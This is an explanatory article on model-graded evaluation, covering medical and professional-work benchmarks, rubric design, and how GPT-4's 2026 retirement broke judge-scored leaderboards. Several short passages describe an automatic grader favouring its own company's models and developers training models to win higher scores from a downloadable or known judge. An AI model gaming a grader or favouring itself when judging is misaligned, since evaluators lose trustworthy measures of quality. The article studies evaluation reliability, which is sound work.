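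OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a comparison made without a model judge. One group of physicians wrote answers, and a separate panel compared them with answers from several models, reviewing 3,500 responses in all. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, the model free users get, above the physicians on every quality it considered. Using a panel answers the objection about the grader, but OpenAI ran the study and compared only its own models with the physicians.

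OpenAI's models may have another advantage that would remain even with a different grader. The company says its network of more than 260 physicians supplies criteria for its evaluations and helps shape ChatGPT's responses. A model trained to suit these physicians could score well on their rubrics without giving better health advice than a rival.

None of these studies followed patients. A reply can meet every criterion and still fail if the reader misunderstands or ignores it. OpenAI also reports that automated monitors flagged 71% fewer health replies for possible factual problems over two months. This measure is closer to real use, but it still doesn't show what happened to the people who read the replies.

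### GDPval, where experts compare the finished work

OpenAI took a different approach in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of professional work released a few months after HealthBench. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a legal document, and an average task takes a professional seven hours. For the 220 tasks in the public set, experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's, without being told which was which, and said which was better. They judged the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, to be as good as the professional's or better on 47.6% of tasks.

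Experts can notice a misleading chart or an awkward layout that nobody thought to put in a rubric, but each comparison took them over an hour. For its main results, OpenAI collected 1,980 comparisons per model, nine for each task.

The company therefore also offers an automatic grader based on GPT-5. It agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. The measure gives half credit when one grader picks a winner and the other calls a tie, so even a grader that always called a tie would score at least 50%.

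The automatic grader came closest to the experts' level of agreement with each other when it judged other companies' models. It did worse on capable OpenAI models, and Patwardhan and colleagues link this to self-preference. It couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, some because they required internet access. OpenAI still recommends expert graders and doesn't consider the automatic one a full substitute.

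The gap between GDPval's 66% and HealthBench's estimated 79% isn't evidence that rubrics work better, because the two benchmarks differ in their tasks, measures and experts. Physicians applying HealthBench's criteria also agreed with one another more often than GDPval's experts did.

### Whether criteria make a judge more dependable

A fairer test has the same judge grade the same answers with and without criteria. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues came close to this with 576 pairs of medical answers where clinicians had agreed which was better. Gemma 4 31B's overall choice matched the clinicians' with a kappa of 0.59. When the team asked it to compare the answers on five separate qualities, its kappa was between 0.57 and 0.61 on four and 0.31 on safety. The clinicians' agreement with one another on safety was also 0.31. The comparison favours the overall verdict, because the team had selected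 pairs with a clear overall winner. Even so, the results suggest that naming a broad quality such as "safety" does little to help a judge.

More specific criteria may improve agreement. In ClinConsensus, where many criteria name a particular drug, dose or test result, two groups of physicians agreed with each other at an average macro F1 of 0.77, compared with 0.67 on HealthBench's consensus criteria. GPT-5.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, averaging 0.76 against the two groups. But it marked criteria as met only 36.9% of the time, compared with 51% and 54% for the physicians, so its scores were much too low by their standards.

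Zheng and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on physicians' verdicts. Training raised its average score from 0.78 to 0.83, and it beat the much larger GPT-5.1. The test used models whose answers were not in the training data, but apparently the same 250 cases, so the trained model may do less well on new cases with new criteria.

Specific criteria can still overlap. ClinConsensus deliberately mixes broad criteria with narrow ones, so a single sentence may earn credit under both. If the rubric in the stroke example also gave five points for saying that the symptoms are urgent, the advice to call an ambulance would meet that criterion too, and the same answer's score would rise from 35% to 48% (12/25). Overlap also makes the grader's errors count more than once, because a grader that misreads the sentence will probably get both criteria wrong.

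Judges fail more seriously when they miss the few words that decide whether an answer is right. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, the 2026 study in which judges overlooked most overstated claims, Chen and colleagues compared two kinds of overstatement. One extends a claim to more situations, such as saying a treatment works for everyone when it worked in adults. The other makes a claim more certain, such as changing "may help" to "helps". All seven judges noticed added certainty less often than extended claims, by an average of 12 percentage points.

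Such a judge could give the same verdict every time and still credit an answer that promises a benefit that is only possible. Chen and colleagues point out that refining a rubric may make verdicts more consistent without making the judge any more sensitive to changes like this. An evaluator can test for this by changing only the decisive words in an answer that meets a criterion and seeing whether the grader's "yes" becomes a "no". In the stroke example, that would mean replacing "call an ambulance now" with "call an ambulance if he isn't better tomorrow".

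## The shutdown of GPT-4 in 2026 and what became of its scores

In 2026 OpenAI switched off GPT-4, the judge for MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and the first version of Arena-Hard. The old scores are still online, but evaluators can no longer test GPT-4 as a judge or use it to score new models.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in several dated versions, called snapshots, which developers used through its API (the interface that lets their programs send requests to a model). OpenAI's developer page, *GPT-4*, describes snapshots as a way to "lock in" one version so that its behaviour stays consistent. Benchmarks need that consistency, but developers can use a snapshot only while OpenAI keeps it running.

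### Which versions went, and when

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 in two rounds. In September 2025, it announced that gpt-4-0314, gpt-4-1106-preview and gpt-4-0125-preview would shut down on March 26, 2026. In April 2026, it announced a second round for October 23, covering gpt-4-0613, gpt-4-turbo and gpt-4-1106-preview, which was already in the first round.

OpenAI almost certainly shut down gpt-4-1106-preview in March. By August, its *Deprecations* page recorded the March shutdown as complete but still included the October entry. In the forum thread *Deprecation notice*, a developer pointed out the duplicate and reported that the model was already unavailable. In a later list, the same developer gave October only for fine-tuned copies, which customers had trained further on their own data. OpenAI did set October as the end date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-4, which may be why the model was listed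 under both dates.

*Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) reported on October 27 that OpenAI had switched off gpt-4-0613 and gpt-4-turbo on October 23, in the second round of shutdowns. By November, OpenAI no longer listed any version of GPT-4 among its upcoming shutdowns.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are separate models from GPT-4 and have their own shutdown dates. OpenAI removed both from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, but left them in the API at that time (OpenAI, 2026). It removed the first version of GPT-4o from the API in October and plans to remove the remaining versions, along with GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1, on January 14, 2027. OpenAI gave three months' notice, although its policy promises at least six months for generally available models, and a customer complained about this on OpenAI's developer forum.

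| Version | Role in the benchmarks | End of API access |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0314 | Opponent in Arena-Hard | March 26, 2026 |
| gpt-4-1106-preview | Judge and opponent in AlpacaEval 2.0 | March 26, 2026 |
| gpt-4-0613 | The version that "gpt-4" came to mean, as in MT-Bench's instructions | October 23, 2026 |
| gpt-4-turbo (April 2024) | Last remaining version of GPT-4 Turbo, Arena-Hard's judge | October 23, 2026 |
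| GPT-4.1 | Grader in HealthBench | January 14, 2027 (planned) |

OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity to keep using a retired model. That might help a company with a large budget, but not an outsider who wants to check a published score.

### What happened to the benchmarks

In March 2026, OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4 model that AlpacaEval 2.0 used as both judge and opponent. The benchmark's maintainers had been careful about the version, and an old release note lists "revert to GPT4 preview 1106" as a bug fix. But a copy of the leaderboard stored in April still named the withdrawn model in both roles. In August, an automated check found that the code released by Dubois and colleagues had not changed for 358 days, so the last change came before OpenAI's first shutdown notice and nobody had set a new default judge since.

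Losing the opponent model does little harm because its answers are stored with the benchmark. After OpenAI shut down text-davinci-003, the opponent in the first version of AlpacaEval, in January 2024, evaluators could still compare new models with its answers. The judge model, however, must be available to grade every new answer.

Replacing the judge may take more than changing its name in the settings. AlpacaEval 2.0 awards partial wins based on the probability the judge gives each verdict, according to *alpaca_eval*, a copy of the documentation on Ecosyste.ms. OpenAI's *Changelog* notes that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, doesn't provide those probabilities. An evaluator could count whole wins instead, or ask for each verdict many times and average the results, but either would change how the score is calculated as well as which model is the judge.

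MT-Bench's instructions, copied in *LLM Judge*, identify the judge only as GPT-4. LMSYS began grading with GPT-4 in March 2023, three months before OpenAI announced gpt-4-0613. People who followed the same instructions at different times may therefore have used different judges without noticing.

Arena-Hard's older documentation, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Arena-Hard-Auto*, names GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Its verdicts have been better preserved than the model itself. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* archives them for 72 models, each on all 500 questions.

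HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, remains available until January. OpenAI continued to use the benchmark in 2026, alongside HealthBench Professional, which has a newer grader. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as a general replacement for GPT-4.1, but it may not be a suitable grader for HealthBench, where scores depend heavily on which model does the grading.

OpenAI first recommended replacing the versions withdrawn in March with GPT-5 or GPT-4.1. Those models are also due to shut down, GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, and GPT-4.1 five weeks later. An evaluator who switched to either in March would need a third judge within ten months.

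### Why a new judge breaks the comparison

Suppose three models each answer 100 questions. The old judge accepts every right answer but also fluently written wrong answers, while the new judge accepts only right answers.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| Wrong but fluent answers | 5 | 25 | 20 |
| Plainly wrong answers | 25 | 15 | 30 |
| Score from the old judge | 75 | 85 | 70 |
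| Score from the new judge | 70 | 60 | 50 |

The old judge ranks B first and the new judge ranks A first. Suppose model D comes out after the old judge is shut down, and the new judge gives it 65. Compared with the old scores, D looks like the worst of the four models, but the new judge would rank it second.

Adding a fixed number of points to D's score doesn't solve the problem, because the old judge scored A five points higher than the new one did, but B 25 points higher. If the difference for D fell in that range, its old score would have been between 70 and 90, which could put it anywhere from tied for last to first.

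The simplest precaution is to give the new score a new name. Arena renamed its Bash Recovery score Bash Reliability in October 2026, when a model judge replaced simple rules for deciding whether an agent had made a mistake with a computer command. The old rules had sometimes counted an empty search as a failure. The new name makes it harder to mistake the two scores for one continuous series.

### Eight judges on four sets of answers

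The three models in the example are invented. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested what happens when an evaluator replaces a real judge with a larger model or the same company's next release. The study used four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of M2, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax. Two other models, GLM-5.1 and mimo-v2-pro, served as reference points.

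The judges graded 419 pairs of answers from LLMBar, the set of trick questions, 894 pairs from a broader set called PandaLM, and 1,997 pairs from Chatbot Arena. They also graded 200 answers to technical questions on a three-level scale. The table shows how often the verdicts matched the reference labels:

| Test set | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
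| PandaLM | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| Technical answers | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

The largest Qwen judge was much better than the smallest on the trick questions and somewhat better on the Arena votes, but no better on the other two sets. Most of the gain on LLMBar came from the first step up in size, to 4 billion parameters, which raised accuracy to 61.7%. The researchers ran 18 comparisons between neighbouring sizes or releases on the three sets of pairs. After they corrected for the number of tests, only that first step made a statistically significant difference, and only on LLMBar and the Arena votes. No MiniMax release differed from the one before it by more than 2.2 points.

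The MiniMax result doesn't mean that an evaluator can safely swap one release for the next. Two judges that are each right on 85 of 100 pairs might make the same 15 mistakes, or entirely different ones and disagree on 30 pairs. Yang and colleagues measured accuracy, not how a ranking of models would change, so equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal leaderboard scores. They also didn't test GPT-4 or its OpenAI successors.

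On LLMBar, more accurate judges were less biased by the order of the answers. The smallest Qwen model changed its verdict on 32.0% of pairs when the answers were swapped, compared with 11.7% to 14.7% for the four MiniMax releases. The newest of these, M2.7, had the highest rate, so upgrading a judge doesn't necessarily reduce this bias.

The software around the judge can change the score too. When Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate their verdicts, accuracy rose by as much as 31.7 points between the first round and the last. But whenever the program couldn't read a first-round reply, it recorded a vote for answer A, and it didn't save the replies. Some of the apparent improvement may have come from replies becoming easier for the program to read. A new judge that words its verdicts differently could cause the same problem on any benchmark that uses a script to read them. The researchers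 recommend reporting how many replies the program could read and what it did with the rest.

### Judges that nobody can withdraw

An evaluator can download an open-weight judge and keep the files, so no company can switch it off. Prometheus 2, released in 2024, was an early open model built for grading. Developers trained some open judges on GPT-4's verdicts, which preserves some of GPT-4's grading preferences and mistakes.

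General-purpose open models can also act as judges. AlpacaEval's maintainers compared Llama 3 70B with GPT-4 on their human-graded answers, and the copy at Ecosyste.ms gives the results:

| | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the human majority | 69.2% | 67.5% |
| Cost per 1,000 verdicts | $13.60 | $0.40 |
| Chose the longer answer | 68% | 79% |
| Rank correlation with people, nine models | 0.97 | 0.90 |

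Llama agreed with people almost as often at a small fraction of the cost, but it favoured long answers much more. The documentation advises against judges that choose the longer answer more than about 70% of the time. Newer open judges may do better, since Gemma 4 31B roughly matched GPT-4.1 on HealthBench's shared criteria.

An open judge makes future scores comparable with one another, but not with those GPT-4 gave. Someone also has to supply the hardware to run it and keep the prompt and software unchanged. Because anyone can download the judge, developers can test their models against it as often as they like and train them to get higher scores from it.

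### Grading the old answers again

To connect old scores with new ones, an evaluator can have the old and new judges grade the same stored answers. It's best to do this before the old judge shuts down, while both can still grade every answer several times. The repeated grades show how much of the difference between the judges' scores is ordinary variation in their verdicts.

Evaluators who missed the deadline can still have a new judge grade the stored answers and compare its verdicts with GPT-4's saved ones. LMSYS offers both answers and verdicts for some of the models on MT-Bench. For Arena-Hard, Stanford's archive has the verdicts, and anyone who also has the answers could repeat the grading. Grading all 72 models would cost about $1,800 at the $25 per model that LMSYS quoted in 2024.

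This shows which of the old models would move up or down under the new judge. It can't show how GPT-4 would have scored a model released after the shutdown, and an estimate of that score may cover a wide range, as in the example with model D.

Human verdicts make the comparison more useful, because a disagreement between two judges doesn't show which is right. Zheng and colleagues published their experts' votes on MT-Bench, so anyone can check a new judge against the same votes used to check GPT-4, as Norman and colleagues did.

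None of this works unless someone has kept the answers, because the models being graded also shut down and nobody can then ask them the questions again. In October 2026, a user of OpenAI's forum asked for archived outputs and benchmark data from a version of GPT-3.5 that had shut down two years earlier, and had received no reply by mid-November. OpenAI also planned to close Evals, its service for running tests, on November 30, 2026, so developers who kept their tests there had to move them.

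If a benchmark's maintainers publish every question, answer and verdict, other people can regrade the answers by hand or with any future judge. But published questions can end up in training data, as happened with GSM8K, and conversations with real users may contain private information. The maintainers could instead keep some of the material private and show it only to outside auditors, though everyone else would have to trust those auditors.

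### The case for letting GPT-4 go

A permanent GPT-4 judge would have kept favouring the first answer in close comparisons and accepting wrong solutions to problems it couldn't solve. Newer judges are often much better at checking facts and reasoning, as their JudgeBench results showed.

GPT-4 was also expensive. In May 2026 OpenAI still charged $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, compared with $2 and $10 for GPT-6.1 Sol when it came out that September. Newer models may write more before they reach a verdict, which would reduce the saving.

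Scores would not have been fully comparable over time even if GPT-4 had remained the judge. If developers learn which kinds of answers GPT-4 rates highly and train their models to produce them, an 80% win rate in 2026 is weaker evidence of quality than the same rate in 2023. Having a well-tested current judge grade old and new answers together is a better way to measure improvement since 2023 than comparing a new score with one GPT-4 gave at the time.
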